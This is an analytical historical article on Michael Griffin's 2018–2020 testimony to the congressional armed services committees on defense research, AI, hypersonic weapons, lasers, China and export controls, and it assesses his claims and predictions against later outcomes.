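# Michael Griffin's testimony to Congress on defense research, AI and China, 2018–2020

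## Griffin's office and his January 2018 confirmation hearing

Michael D. Griffin, an American aerospace engineer, was the first Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, serving from February 2018 to July 2020. The under secretary is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and sets its research priorities. Griffin testified to the Senate and House Armed Services committees, which oversee the Pentagon and write the yearly defense authorization act, the law that sets defense policy and authorizes programs. His main theme was that the United States was losing its technical lead, above all to China. Artificial intelligence (AI) came up as part of that contest, as did autonomy, the ability of a vehicle or weapon to carry out a task without a person directing each step.

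A witness at such a hearing submits a written statement, summarizes it aloud and then takes questions from members, who each have a few minutes. Members who run out of time send questions for the record afterwards, and the committee prints the written answers with the transcript. Officials' written statements first go through several layers of clearance. In April 2018 the House committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, complained that nobody had read Griffin's statement because it had arrived that morning, and he blamed those layers, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), the printed record of the hearing. Griffin said the fault was his own. His spoken answers are probably a better guide to his own views than his written statements, though many of the figures he gave aloud are round.

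### From missile defense to the Pentagon's top technology job

Nominees also answer written questions before their confirmation hearing. Griffin answered 168, which appear in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Griffin* (2018). Two were about his career. He had been deputy for technology at the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the forerunner of the Missile Defense Agency, where he directed work on interceptors, sensors and directed energy weapons, which use a laser or microwaves. He wrote that the results of that work were now in the missile defense fields of California and Alaska.

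He moved to NASA in 1991, first to run exploration and then as chief engineer. Later he headed divisions of a space company, one of which made satellite-navigation receivers, and served as president of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm. He became NASA's administrator in 2005, returned the Space Shuttle to flight after the loss of *Columbia*, and began using commercial companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. He listed seven degrees from six universities. His account of this aerospace career mentions no work on AI.

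Several of his later arguments drew on his experience in these jobs. At In-Q-Tel he had learned that nine in ten young technology companies fail, and that the Pentagon must deal with them early and on their own terms if it wants the products of those that succeed. In the spring of 2017 he was still running a smaller company, and he told the House committee how much overhead it took to satisfy the government's auditors. He promoted laser weapons throughout 2018, having been in charge of that research 27 years before.

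### Why Congress split the old acquisition office

For years a single under secretary, for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, had overseen both the Pentagon's research and its purchases. The defense authorization act for 2017 split the job in two on February 1, 2018. The under secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment would buy and maintain weapons, and the under secretary for Research and Engineering would develop new ones until the Pentagon committed to production. Griffin called this the first major defense reorganization since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986.

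Thornberry said that Congress had wanted a "primary driver of innovation" in the department. Griffin gave Senator David Perdue a more practical reason in April 2018, in a hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020). He argued that engineers almost never get a new system right the first time, so an organization devoted to early development lets them make their mistakes when errors cost far less than they would once a weapon is in production or in soldiers' hands.

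The law requires a civilian with an extensive technical background and experience of managing complex technology programs, as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*, the questions for a later nominee, records. The office came with a good deal to manage. AIAA's *Hon. Michael Griffin*, a speaker's page for an aerospace institute's 2019 defense forum, lists what he oversaw:

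- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research;
- the Missile Defense Agency;
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons;
- the Defense Innovation Unit, which courts commercial technology firms;
- the department's laboratories.

The 2018 National Defense Strategy set the new office's direction. Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis released it later in January, after Griffin's confirmation hearing. The strategy put competition with China and Russia first and named the technologies to modernize. At an April Senate hearing she chaired, Senator Joni Ernst listed them as advanced computing, big data analytics, AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy, hypersonics and biotechnology. Griffin drew about ten modernization priorities of his own from the strategy and told Ernst that his office would work to the "scale and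 timeline" it called for.

Griffin said with regret that he had contributed nothing to the document, but he thought it "should be our bible." In his reading, China and Russia threatened the country's existence, while terrorism and the wars in the Middle East were difficult problems that did not.

### What the senators asked

Griffin testified on January 18, 2018 alongside three nominees for Navy and Air Force posts. The hearing lasted just under two hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Nominations* (2018), and much of it was about military construction, polluted groundwater and the cost of the F-35 fighter. Defense News (2018) reported the same day that Griffin had faced few tough questions, which seems right. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called him one of the most qualified people to come up for the job in a very long time, but also reminded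 him that he was there to be chief technology officer, not to manage space programs.

In his opening remarks, Griffin (2018, *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*) called for "new and aggressive investment" in eight areas. He listed autonomous systems first and AI with machine learning second, followed by space defense, electronic warfare, hypersonics, advanced computing, strategic weapons, and nuclear command and control. The list omitted directed energy, which he pressed hard for in April. He did not name AI at any other point that morning.

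Senator Gary Peters of Michigan gave Griffin an opening to say more. Peters had just come from the Detroit auto show, and he described a race with China to build AI that could drive a car through a city. He said the winner would gain a military advantage as well as a commercial one. But his question was about the "valley of death," the stage at which promising research fails to become a product or a weapon, and Griffin answered that question.

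Moving technology out of the laboratory was "really, the hardest problem we have," Griffin said. "We do not suffer from lack of innovation." He said that inventors rarely know how troops use equipment in the field. Weapons program managers, he said, face immediate deadlines and problems, so when they must choose between a new capability and delivering what they already owe, they choose the delivery. He also said that money set aside for the handover is hard to protect. In his written answers, he added that developers want to take risks, while program managers want to avoid them.

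Griffin told Peters that the Pentagon had no real technology transition offices. He wanted to put someone in charge of the task, outside DARPA and the weapons programs, but offered this as "just an idea." When Ernst and Senator Martin Heinrich raised the valley of death again in April, his "quick answer" was instead to build prototypes good enough for real operators to use and to find the faults before production.

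Senators Elizabeth Warren and Angus King suspected that Congress had just made the handover from research to acquisition harder by splitting responsibility for the two. Warren worried that research would drift further from what the services buy. King said that Congress had turned one job into two and that the handover between them could fail. Griffin told Warren that he shared the concern but strongly supported the split because it gave development its own leader. He answered King with the example of the Air Force's GPS satellites, which had begun as a couple of prototypes and some ground tests and then moved smoothly into full acquisition. He had already cited the F-117 stealth fighter, whose first six operational prototypes took 32 months. These cases show that the Pentagon once managed the handover well, but both are decades-old successes, and no senator asked about prototypes from the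 same years that led to nothing.

Ernst asked about China, and what military inferiority would look like if the Pentagon could not buy weapons faster. Griffin said that he could "hardly classify myself as an expert" on what the Chinese were doing. He said he did know the American side, where there were "too many people who can say no," and he cited hypersonic flight tests as an example of how far the United States had fallen behind in pace. "We are not out of talent, but we are out of time," he added.

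The remaining questions brought mostly promises of support:

- Tom Cotton asked about airborne defenses that would shoot down a North Korean missile while its engines still burned. Griffin said that this had been feasible for years and that the country had lacked the will.
- Heinrich asked about a new program to move directed energy weapons out of the laboratory, and Griffin said he would "absolutely love" to take it on.
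- Kirsten Gillibrand raised the supply of microchips. It frightened him, Griffin said, that so much of it came from abroad, and he was ready to see the government support American manufacturers.
- Warren asked him to back DARPA, the Strategic Capabilities Office and the Defense Innovation Unit, then still labeled "Experimental." He gave his "unequivocal and strong support," which mattered because, as Federal News Network reported, the last two had an uncertain future under an administration inclined to discard Obama-era projects.

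Warren also pressed Griffin on climate change. In 2007, when he ran NASA, he had declined to call it a problem, but he now agreed that it threatened national security. Thomas (2018) reported in *DOD Nominees Griffin and Roper Outline Defense Technology Needs at Hearing* that the committee approved his nomination within about a week. Griffin said he started work on February 20.

### AI in the written answers

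The 168 written answers have a little more on AI than the hearing does. The committee asked what role commercial companies should have in a dozen technologies, including AI. Griffin replied in three sentences that the Pentagon should use the large commercial investments in AI and machine learning, but that this was an area "where trust is necessary and challenging to attain," so the government would have to do some development of its own to supplement what it bought. He did not say whether by trust he meant that a system works reliably, that an enemy has not tampered with it, or that a commander can understand what it does. He gave a similar answer on robotics, saying the department should rely heavily on commercial work but keep some development in government hands for missions that need a high level of trust. On drones, he expected the department to draw on commercial products while protecting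 its own security interests.

Elsewhere he called continued investment in autonomy, microelectronics and AI "critical to near future warfighting missions." When the committee asked for his highest technology priorities, he named ten near-term opportunities, with hypersonics first and autonomy second. AI was not on the list, and the closest item was data analytics. The two answers are somewhat inconsistent, but neither should be read as a settled ranking, because he was not yet in office and "I do not yet know" is a common reply in the document.

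The committee's list of questions covered AI only in terms of where to get the technology. The committee did not ask Griffin about policy on autonomous weapons, such as whether a machine may choose and attack a target without a person's approval, and he did not raise the subject.

### "Powers to offer advice"

In a written question, the committee told Griffin that in the new office he would have less authority to direct and decide than earlier under secretaries for acquisition, and asked how he would guide the department anyway. He answered that he would set direction, build prototypes and work closely with operators. Asked whether his powers were adequate, he noted that the 2017 act had not given him authority to direct the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force on matters within his responsibility, but he recommended no change. The new under secretary for acquisition did have that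 authority.

Griffin was franker about his authority on April 17, eight weeks into the job. When Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama asked how the "broad and sweeping powers" that Congress had given him were working out, Griffin said they were more "broad and sweeping powers to offer advice" and that what he really had was "the power to persuade." He also told the hearing about a four-star general who wanted money to buy drones so that his own people could work out how to defeat a swarm of them. Griffin thought it was an excellent idea, but neither of them had the power to move the money.

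Heinrich had seen some of this, and the next day asked him what he meant. Griffin replied that he lacked the authority to direct funding or programs, which left the office "persuasive or advisory in nature." He did not want to run weapons programs. He said Congress had been right to return those to the services, and that the Secretary of Defense's staff was generally the wrong place for them. He wanted a role like that of a company's vice president for programs, who leaves a program manager in place when the manager goes off course but orders a change of plan, "because I am the boss and I said so." He had run two companies, he said, and "we did not run them on the committee system." At the Pentagon, his office would control the money and overall direction of programs that the services ran from day to day, and its decisions would be binding after consultation.

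The complaint needs some qualification, because DARPA reported to Griffin, and he told Heinrich in written answers after the hearing that his office would manage a budget line for high-energy laser development, for which the Pentagon had requested $69.53 million. But he could not overrule the Army, Navy or Air Force, whose programs turn research into equipment for the troops, the step he had called the hardest problem. Heinrich agreed that the services should follow the direction Griffin set, but he offered no legislation and Griffin did not ask for any. Griffin closed the hearing by thanking the senators for "good regulatory authorities," probably meaning the faster contracting rules that Congress had recently passed. Those rules helped him buy things but gave him no power over the services.

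### Appearances before the Armed Services committees

According to the witness lists, Griffin appeared before the committees at least three times in the first four months of 2018. Hearings on the research budget followed in March 2019 and March 2020.

| Date | Committee | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 18, 2018 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Nominations | Griffin, Phyllis Bayer, John Henderson, William Roper |
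| April 17, 2018 | House Armed Services Committee | Promoting a culture of innovation in the Defense Department | Griffin; Eric Schmidt, former chairman of Google, for the Defense Innovation Board |
| April 18, 2018 | Senate Armed Services Committee, Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Accelerating new technologies to meet emerging threats | Griffin alone |

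## April 2018: the AI center, self-driving supply vehicles and the pace of development

Griffin said more about AI at the House and Senate hearings of April 17 and 18, 2018, though it was not his main subject at either. Eric Schmidt, who testified with him in the House, led the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Schmidt told the House that Griffin's top priority was hypersonics and his own was AI. Ambrose (2018) divided the two men's testimony in much the same way in *New DOD R&D Chief Outlines Vision for Jumpstarting Military Innovation*.

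Griffin's written statement to the House Armed Services Committee listed AI as one of ten modernization efforts. Autonomy, which had been near the top of both his January lists, was not one of them.

### The AI center and the 592 projects

Representative Elise Stefanik of New York reminded the witnesses that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and asked Griffin what the Pentagon was doing about AI. He described a plan for a Pentagon-wide AI center, which Schmidt's board had recommended and Mattis had just promised. "So that, I believe, comes under my area," Griffin said. His office was working that week on who should lead the center, where to put it and how to focus the department's other research through it.

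Griffin told Stefanik he had heard in a recent briefing that the department had 592 separate AI-related projects, but warned that he could not verify the number. "We need to bring some focus to all of that," he said. He did not describe any of the projects.

When Senator Gary Peters asked about the center the next day, Griffin repeated the figure, this time for projects that "have AI as some piece of them," which could include a large weapons program with one small AI component. He said the projects ranged from basic research to tools that troops could use almost immediately, and that only some belonged in the center. Military Times printed the number a week later without his caveat.

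Griffin also told Peters that the Pentagon was due to send Congress a report on its AI strategy in about two months. Peters, who was drafting language for the defense authorization act to help the department adopt commercial AI, asked what else Congress could do. Griffin said Congress didn't need to do anything for now, because the department could manage with its existing authorities. He admitted to Peters, "I better asked than answered your question." His answer about authorities was odd, because he had complained earlier in the hearing that he could only advise and persuade.

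### Who got the center

The strategy reached Congress on time; the law firm Covington (2018) noted that the Pentagon delivered it in June. It was classified, but the department released an unclassified summary the following February, according to the AI center director's statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019).

On June 27, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and put it under Dana Deasy, the new chief information officer. Ten weeks earlier, Griffin had told Stefanik that the center came under his area. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that Shanahan's memo left Griffin to promote new AI technologies but gave him no clear role in the center.

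Schmidt's written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), suggests a reason. He called the Pentagon's trouble with AI "more of an organizational than a technical problem." The center his board had proposed 18 months earlier would adapt commercial technology to operational problems and leave research to DARPA and the laboratories. Shanahan's memo gave the new center similar work, supplying common standards, tools and shared data to the whole department, and required the services to coordinate with Deasy on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. Much of that is ordinary work for a chief information officer, with little of the early development that Congress had created Griffin's office to lead.

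A December 2021 memo replaced the center with a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In August 2025, another memo put that office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post Griffin had left five years earlier.

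The Congressional Research Service called the 2025 move "an effective demotion." Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the AI center's first director, said it signaled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority." Supporters expected the move to bring research and deployment closer together. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had helped the office work faster, though someone in his position was unlikely to criticize it. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 on President Trump's order. The Pentagon said that the mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

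### Self-driving supply vehicles

Peters told Griffin that some people saw the self-driving car as the "moonshot" for AI. He said that software that could drive safely through Washington or New York would be ready for every industry and for war. He added that being first in AI might be "everything, in a lot of ways."

Griffin agreed that AI was critical but did not want to become "overly occupied with the new shiny object." He predicted that the Army would have self-driving vehicles "in theater," meaning in a war zone, before self-driving cars were on the streets. He said both would use the same core technology, so the Pentagon had to use what the car companies were developing.

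He had two reasons. The first was that, he said, 52 percent of casualties in theater were soldiers delivering food, fuel and other supplies. The second was that the job looked easier than city driving. A supply vehicle would not have to deal with pedestrians and road signs, so "a relatively simple AI driving algorithm" would be enough. He said the Pentagon could not do this yet, but it might be "an early win."

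The 52 percent figure is hard to check. Griffin credited the example to Mattis and said he was adding the numbers himself, but he named no study, war or period. He probably meant Iraq and Afghanistan, where supply convoys were frequent targets. He also did not say whether the figure covered only drivers or also the troops guarding them, who may still be needed to escort driverless trucks.

Griffin was wrong to predict that the Army would have self-driving vehicles in war zones before the public had them on American streets. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. In 2020 the Army was still testing driverless trucks and had none in regular service in a war zone.

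His second reason was probably the weak one. Roads in a war zone are often bad and an enemy is trying to stop the vehicle, though there may be fewer pedestrians and road signs. The Army also has to deliver fuel where the troops are, while a taxi company can start with well-mapped streets and good weather. In 2018 the Army was about to give two divisions a more modest robot to test, which Military Times described as a "gear mule" to carry a squad's equipment.

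The day before, Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska had asked Griffin about something he had heard, that Russia was putting more emphasis on battlefield robots than the United States was. Griffin replied that he did not know Russia's position and was "really only cursorily familiar with our own."

### A technology the government does not control

Representative Rick Larsen of Washington said that the government had controlled the atomic bomb and the space program because it developed them, but that private companies were already driving AI and quantum computing. He doubted that small Pentagon programs for borrowing people and technology from industry were enough, and asked whether the government could make an investment big enough "to set the foundation."

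Griffin replied that companies would, and should, do what was good for them. He said the Pentagon should adopt their advances and spend its own money on the tasks it wanted done. "We are trying to build up AI to solve defense problems," he said, and he believed the challenge would attract industry's specialists. Schmidt added that research money from DARPA and other government sources had started many of the industries he had worked in. Larsen said he would like "a better answer," and his time ran out.

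Larsen's dissatisfaction seems fair. Griffin had explained how the Pentagon could use commercial AI, but Larsen was worried about depending on a technology whose direction the government did not set. Griffin raised a related problem in his written statement: because many advances would come from commercial companies, rival states and armed groups would have access to them too, and the American military advantage would erode. At both hearings his remedy was to move faster, because if everyone can get the same technology, the advantage goes to whoever turns it into equipment first.

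That depends on companies being willing to help, and Stefanik had reason to doubt that they were. Some had told members of Congress they were reluctant to work with the Pentagon, and employees at Google were questioning Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyze surveillance video. She asked Schmidt how to overcome this skepticism. Schmidt, who still advised Google's parent company, said that because of his two roles he had stayed out of the details and could not answer questions about Maven. He guessed that the industry would agree on principles for the appropriate use of AI. Stefanik did not ask Griffin, and he did not join in.

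Schmidt was less reserved in his written statement, calling Maven "the most successful DoD effort to deliver AI to date" and urging the Pentagon to continue in the same direction. By the end of June, Google was withdrawing from the contract because employees objected that the video analysis could help to target drone strikes. Breaking Defense reported that the contract had started at $9 million and that Google had expected it to grow to $250 million. Shanahan nevertheless made Maven the new AI center's first major project. Griffin had told Larsen that the Pentagon's problems would attract specialists, but the nature of the work had driven some away at Google.

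Nobody asked Griffin in either public session how much control people should keep over autonomous weapons, though the subject may have come up in the closed session the House committee held afterward. In his two prepared statements, he treated autonomous systems as a technology to pursue and did not discuss human control of them. Schmidt did mention ethics in his statement, asking for "an appropriate, ethical, and responsible framework" for military AI, and Shanahan called in his June memo for a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety."

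### Prototypes before requirements

Both hearings were mainly about why the Pentagon takes so long to develop anything. Schmidt told the House about a sailor on a minesweeper who was beaming because his computer had just been upgraded from Windows 95 to Windows XP, a system released in 2001. "We have fantastic people who are trapped in a very bad system," he said. Griffin said he could hardly agree more.

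Griffin put much of the blame on requirements, the written statements of what a new system must do. The department's rules make officials settle these before asking companies for proposals. He told Senator Martin Heinrich that this was backwards, because engineers do not know what current technology will allow until they have built and tested something. An official who has to write the requirement first will ask only for what is already known to be possible, so the process mostly delivers what the Pentagon already has. "I am never, ever going to write a requirement" for anything else, Griffin said, because he might not be able to get it.

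Griffin wanted to reverse the order of development, with engineers building a prototype, letting real operators use it and fixing its faults before writing the requirements for the production version. Schmidt called the requirements process "the single greatest barrier to rapid technological advancement" and said that development cycles had grown to 10, 12 or 15 years. By the time the hardware arrives, Griffin added, "you no longer want it, because it is out of date."

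Trial and error suits software, including most AI, because developers can change it every week. Griffin, a former software developer, insisted that hardware development works the same way. But in a written answer to Representative Mike Gallagher, he noted that hardware takes 8 to 12 years to develop, which puts off many venture investors. Software's share of American venture capital had risen from 55 percent in 2006 to 92 percent in 2017. Hardware engineers can also work by trial and error, but each trial takes longer and broken equipment costs money.

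Griffin's approach also required Congress to tolerate failed tests. He told Senator David Perdue that the government treated any mistake in development as a punishable offense, so a rational program manager would do everything possible to prevent one. In his view, only missing the final goal counted as failure. He said the senators should "ding" him if he did not deliver a promised laser weapon within a few years, but not if one of several designs broke in the desert along the way. He told Peters that he wanted to avoid repeating mistakes.

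Representative Liz Cheney asked what stood in the way of faster weapons development. Griffin said he did not want to cut engineering tests, only "the number of people who think they have a right to an opinion." He asked the House committee to let the department decide how to reach its goals and to hold it "accountable for outcomes instead of processes." But some of the outcomes he promised were five or ten years away, and he left office in July 2020. If a committee ignores the steps along the way, the officials responsible may be gone before it can judge the results.

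### The general's drones

Griffin's best example of the problem was the general who could not get money for drones to experiment with. Schmidt called swarming drones a good example of an AI problem.

Representative Austin Scott of Georgia disputed that Griffin was powerless to help the general. "Show me the language that prohibits you," he said, and he offered to help remove it from the law. Griffin conceded that no such language existed. But he said that no law specifically gave him or the general permission either, and that people in the executive branch presume they may not do what nobody has authorized. Scott took this as proof that the obstacle was the Pentagon's culture. He cited the Army's new pistol, which had taken ten years to buy for reasons the Army could not explain.

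Griffin then gave a second, better reason. He said that spending money on a purpose such as countering drone swarms would be inappropriate unless Congress had authorized and appropriated it for that purpose. Scott was right that no law banned the experiment, but Griffin could lawfully pay for it only with money Congress had provided for such work. The next day Griffin told Perdue that culture generally held the department back more than laws and regulations did.

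In his written answers to Heinrich, he put more emphasis on money. He asked for flexible accounts for prototypes and experiments, and for higher limits on how much the services could move between programs without congressional approval, since waiting for it could delay an upgrade by up to two years. Schmidt had suggested a similar approach in the House hearing, with a modest fund that the Pentagon could spend as it saw fit and Congress would review every six months or so. Thornberry was interested and wondered aloud how to write a trial version into law, but he expected trouble persuading the appropriators.

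## China's weapons, stolen technology and export controls, 2018–2019

Griffin argued for speed because of what he thought China had already built. On April 17, 2018, Representative Mike Rogers asked him about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. Griffin called the subject his "number one hot button." He said the most significant advance by any American adversary was a Chinese system that could strike targets thousands of kilometers away with conventional (non-nuclear) warheads.

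### Little warning for the carriers

Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that a hypersonic missile could come from any direction and that American defenses would not detect it until it was within several hundred kilometers. At five times the speed of sound, roughly 1.5 kilometers a second, a missile covers 500 kilometers in under six minutes. In that time, a ship's crew would have to identify it, guess where it will turn, and shoot at it. Griffin feared that the threat could keep American aircraft carriers away from a war in the Pacific. He said a tactical weapon would have "strategic import" because the United States depends on carriers to project power overseas.

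Griffin did not explain in public why detection comes so late. Long-range ballistic missiles fly high enough into space for radar to detect them from far away, but a hypersonic glider flies much lower, so the curve of the Earth hides it from radar for longer. American satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that launches it, so the attack would not be a complete surprise, but no one can tell from the launch where a maneuvering weapon will land.

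Griffin was less certain about how far along the Chinese were. He told the House that the system was "pretty mature," and the next day he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that China "has fielded or can field, is close to fielding" it. His assessment was about right, as China paraded the DF-17, a missile with a hypersonic glider, in October 2019.

Griffin blamed the United States for the gap. He told Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia that the country's rivals had built their weapons largely on earlier American research, but he did not say whether they had read that research or stolen it. In June he said the United States could have turned the same work into weapons but had decided that no threat required them. He also said DARPA had basically one wind tunnel it could use for hypersonic research, which belonged to NASA.

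### What Griffin promised in return

Griffin wanted American hypersonic missiles based first on land and at sea, and later on aircraft. He praised the Navy's October 2017 flight test of an experimental missile, but objected to waiting up to two and a half years for the next test and asked why it was not scheduled for August.

Liz Cheney asked Griffin whether the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was an obstacle. The 1987 treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Griffin said it did not hinder research, but he questioned why the United States was still obeying rules that "our adversaries have abdicated." China had never signed the treaty, so only Russia could have broken it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

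For defense, Griffin wanted lasers, which could also deal with swarms of drones. He told the senators that the United States would never win a "man-to-man conflict" with China, so it needed better technology. No rival had such lasers, and he hoped to make the others catch up for once. Rogers pointed out that directed energy had "been 5 years away forever." Griffin's most advanced example that week was a 35-kilowatt laboratory laser, with about a third of the power he wanted on an Army vehicle. His written statement of March 2019 added two nearer-term goals.

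| Promise or goal | Griffin's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Second Navy hypersonic flight test | August 2018 or August 2019 | Flown in March 2020 |
| 100-kilowatt laser on an Army combat vehicle | Within "a few years" of 2018 | The Army tried 50-kilowatt lasers on Stryker vehicles in the Middle East in 2024; it had no 100-kilowatt version in regular service by 2026 |
| 300-kilowatt laser on an Air Force tanker | 2023 or 2024 | No tanker carried one by 2026 |
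| Megawatt laser in space | About 2028 | None in orbit by 2026 |
| 300-kilowatt lasers built by four teams | 2022 | Lockheed Martin delivered one in 2022 |
| Airborne and land-based laser weapons for special operations | Fiscal year 2024 | The Air Force dropped its plan to fly one on a gunship in 2024 |

The Navy's second flight came almost two and a half years after the first, the longest of the waits Griffin had complained about. At the end of 2025, the Army was still delivering its version of the missile, Dark Eagle, to the first unit.

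Industry built a 300-kilowatt laser on time, but the services could not get lasers of that power onto vehicles and aircraft, where they need a great deal of electricity and cooling and have to withstand dust and vibration. Lasers, Griffin's favorite weapon, ran into the handover problem he had described at his confirmation hearing. In his defense, he had given all the dates on the condition that the country would "persist" with steady funding, and he was in office for only the first two years.

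### "You cannot wall things off"

Representative Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, said that developing technology faster "does not help a whole lot" if rivals get it immediately. He asked how the country could protect what it invented.

Griffin agreed that some programs should be highly classified, but he thought secrecy could only delay rivals. Once a rival knows that something is possible, he said, it will find its own way to do it, even without the original designs. He said "our only recourse" was to "work harder and run faster." Wenstrup then asked whether the United States was doing enough to slow its adversaries down. Griffin replied, "You cannot wall things off, sir, not permanently."

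Griffin opposed giving technology away. He complained that China made companies hand over their intellectual property in order to manufacture there, and called it "remarkably shortsighted" to sign deals on those terms. So he wanted to slow China down a little by withholding technology, but he didn't expect this to produce a lasting lead.

In the Senate the next day, David Perdue, just back from China, said that the Chinese government had put $152 billion into creating a chip industry and that the country's companies and military did research jointly. The $152 billion was probably a plan rather than money already spent, since the figure reported at the time was about $150 billion over ten years. Perdue also said that China was buying American technology, stealing it and inventing its own "at a level that we have not seen." He asked how the Pentagon could speed up, and Griffin repeated his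 usual argument that engineers should be allowed to break things. Neither discussed whether American chipmakers needed comparable support.

### The June 2018 hearing on technology transfer

Griffin sounded much tougher on June 21, when the House committee held a hearing on the loss of military technology to other countries. The House Armed Services Committee's *Military Technology Transfer* (2019) lists him as a witness with two other Pentagon officials and an intelligence officer. Mac Thornberry, the chairman, cited an estimate that stolen intellectual property cost $300 billion a year. The figure appears to come from a private commission's 2013 estimate, which covered theft by all countries.

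Griffin compared China's theft of technology to its building of islands in international waters. He worried more about the pattern of investments, joint ventures and trade practices than about any single theft. He said the government committee that reviews foreign investments looked at "one deal at a time" and missed this pattern. In his view, it also missed the opportunities for spying that came with owning an ordinary company, because every software update could open a path into American networks.

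Griffin said that during the Cold War nobody would have talked about commercial deals with the Soviet Union. He said the United States was admitting 30,000 Chinese PhD students in science and technology, and asked whether it wished to do so. It had not done this with Soviet students. "It is not for me to say whether we should or should not," he added, though the comparison suggested he was opposed.

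*DOD R&D Chief Mike Griffin Suggests US Consider Cold War Stance* (Ambrose, 2018) reports that university associations had already argued that the country must stay open to foreign scholars, and that scientists warned that visa limits could damage American innovation. The Cold War comparison is weak because few Soviet students came and fewer could stay. Researchers at Georgetown University later found that about nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in these fields between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017. Most were therefore adding to the American workforce, though that does not rule out espionage by some.

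Griffin's other answers on universities were milder. Representative Jim Banks of Indiana raised the research partnerships between Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and more than 50 American universities. Griffin said the Pentagon was "not yet as vigilant as we should be" about where research ended up, but he had not spoken to anyone at the Department of Education about it. In a written answer to Representative Jackie Speier, he proposed teaching universities about the threat while keeping "access to the bright minds of students and researchers from around the world."

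AI came up only briefly. The witnesses' joint statement, published by the Department of Defense (2018), put AI first among the technologies that both China and the Pentagon wanted. When Don Bacon asked again about Russian battlefield robots, Griffin still did not know how the two countries compared. He said the Pentagon was "a small player" in autonomy, machine learning and robotics compared with commercial industry. "Now, that is not bad," he said, because industry was the country's biggest asset, as long as companies found it attractive to work with the military. The Pentagon's small role also meant that most of what China might want in AI was in companies and on campuses, outside the Pentagon's control.

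The witnesses repeatedly called for a "whole of government" response. Rick Larsen told them they were throwing the term around "like it is candy at a parade," and noted that the Commerce Department was helping American companies win work on China's overseas building projects. Griffin later largely conceded the point, saying that the Commerce Department exists to promote trade while the intelligence agencies want to protect secrets, and that those aims can conflict.

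### The case against export controls

The joint statement had supported stronger export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but warned that they alone would not stop a determined adversary. In August 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the government to identify "emerging" technologies for control, and AI was an obvious candidate. In his written statement to a House subcommittee on March 28, 2019, Griffin argued against controlling AI exports, labeling the argument "my personal opinion."

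Griffin began with aerospace, where the United States had tried for a generation to protect its lead through export rules, chiefly the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). He accepted that these rules worked in the short term. Over a longer period, he wrote, other countries, including allies, invested in their own products and sold them in a world market that American companies had left. The American companies then faced less competition at home and became less inventive. He invited readers to search the internet for "ITAR free satellite" to find foreign products advertised as having no controlled American parts.

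Griffin feared that Washington was about to repeat this with microelectronics, AI and communications networks, "merely changing the older 'aerospace nouns' for newer nouns." He thought the United States was still ahead because China was trying to steal its technology and sent students to its universities. He would start to worry when others no longer wanted what the United States had.

Griffin wanted the government to keep controls but to say exactly what it was protecting and from whom. He wrote that the country "should not wall off artificial intelligence," though some collections of data might need protection. This distinction is sensible, because researchers publish AI methods freely while a military's sensor recordings are hard to replace. But he gave no example of such data and did not say whether he would control the chips that AI runs on. He also left the whole argument out of his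 spoken opening remarks, which appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for Department of Defense Science and Technology* (2020).

A year earlier, Kevin Wolf (2018), a former export-control official, had told another House committee that excessive controls harm the defense industry and therefore national security, but that lax or outdated controls "have the same effect." Griffin's statement focused almost entirely on the harm from excessive controls.

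### Satellites and AI chips

The history of satellite export controls gives Griffin a good deal of support. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the ITAR list after American companies helped China investigate failed launches. By one commonly cited estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 percent to about 50 percent by 2008. A European manufacturer sold "ITAR-free" satellites that Chinese rockets could launch, and China began exporting its own satellites.

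The rules were probably not the only cause. Demand for satellites collapsed with the telecommunications bust of the early 2000s, and European companies were improving anyway. The ITAR-free satellites turned out to contain controlled American parts that a supplier had misclassified, and the manufacturer dropped the line in 2013. Other countries found it harder to do without American technology than Griffin's internet search suggested. The US government loosened the satellite rules in 2014. Within a few years of Griffin's statement, SpaceX was building more satellites than the rest of the world combined, mostly for its own internet service.

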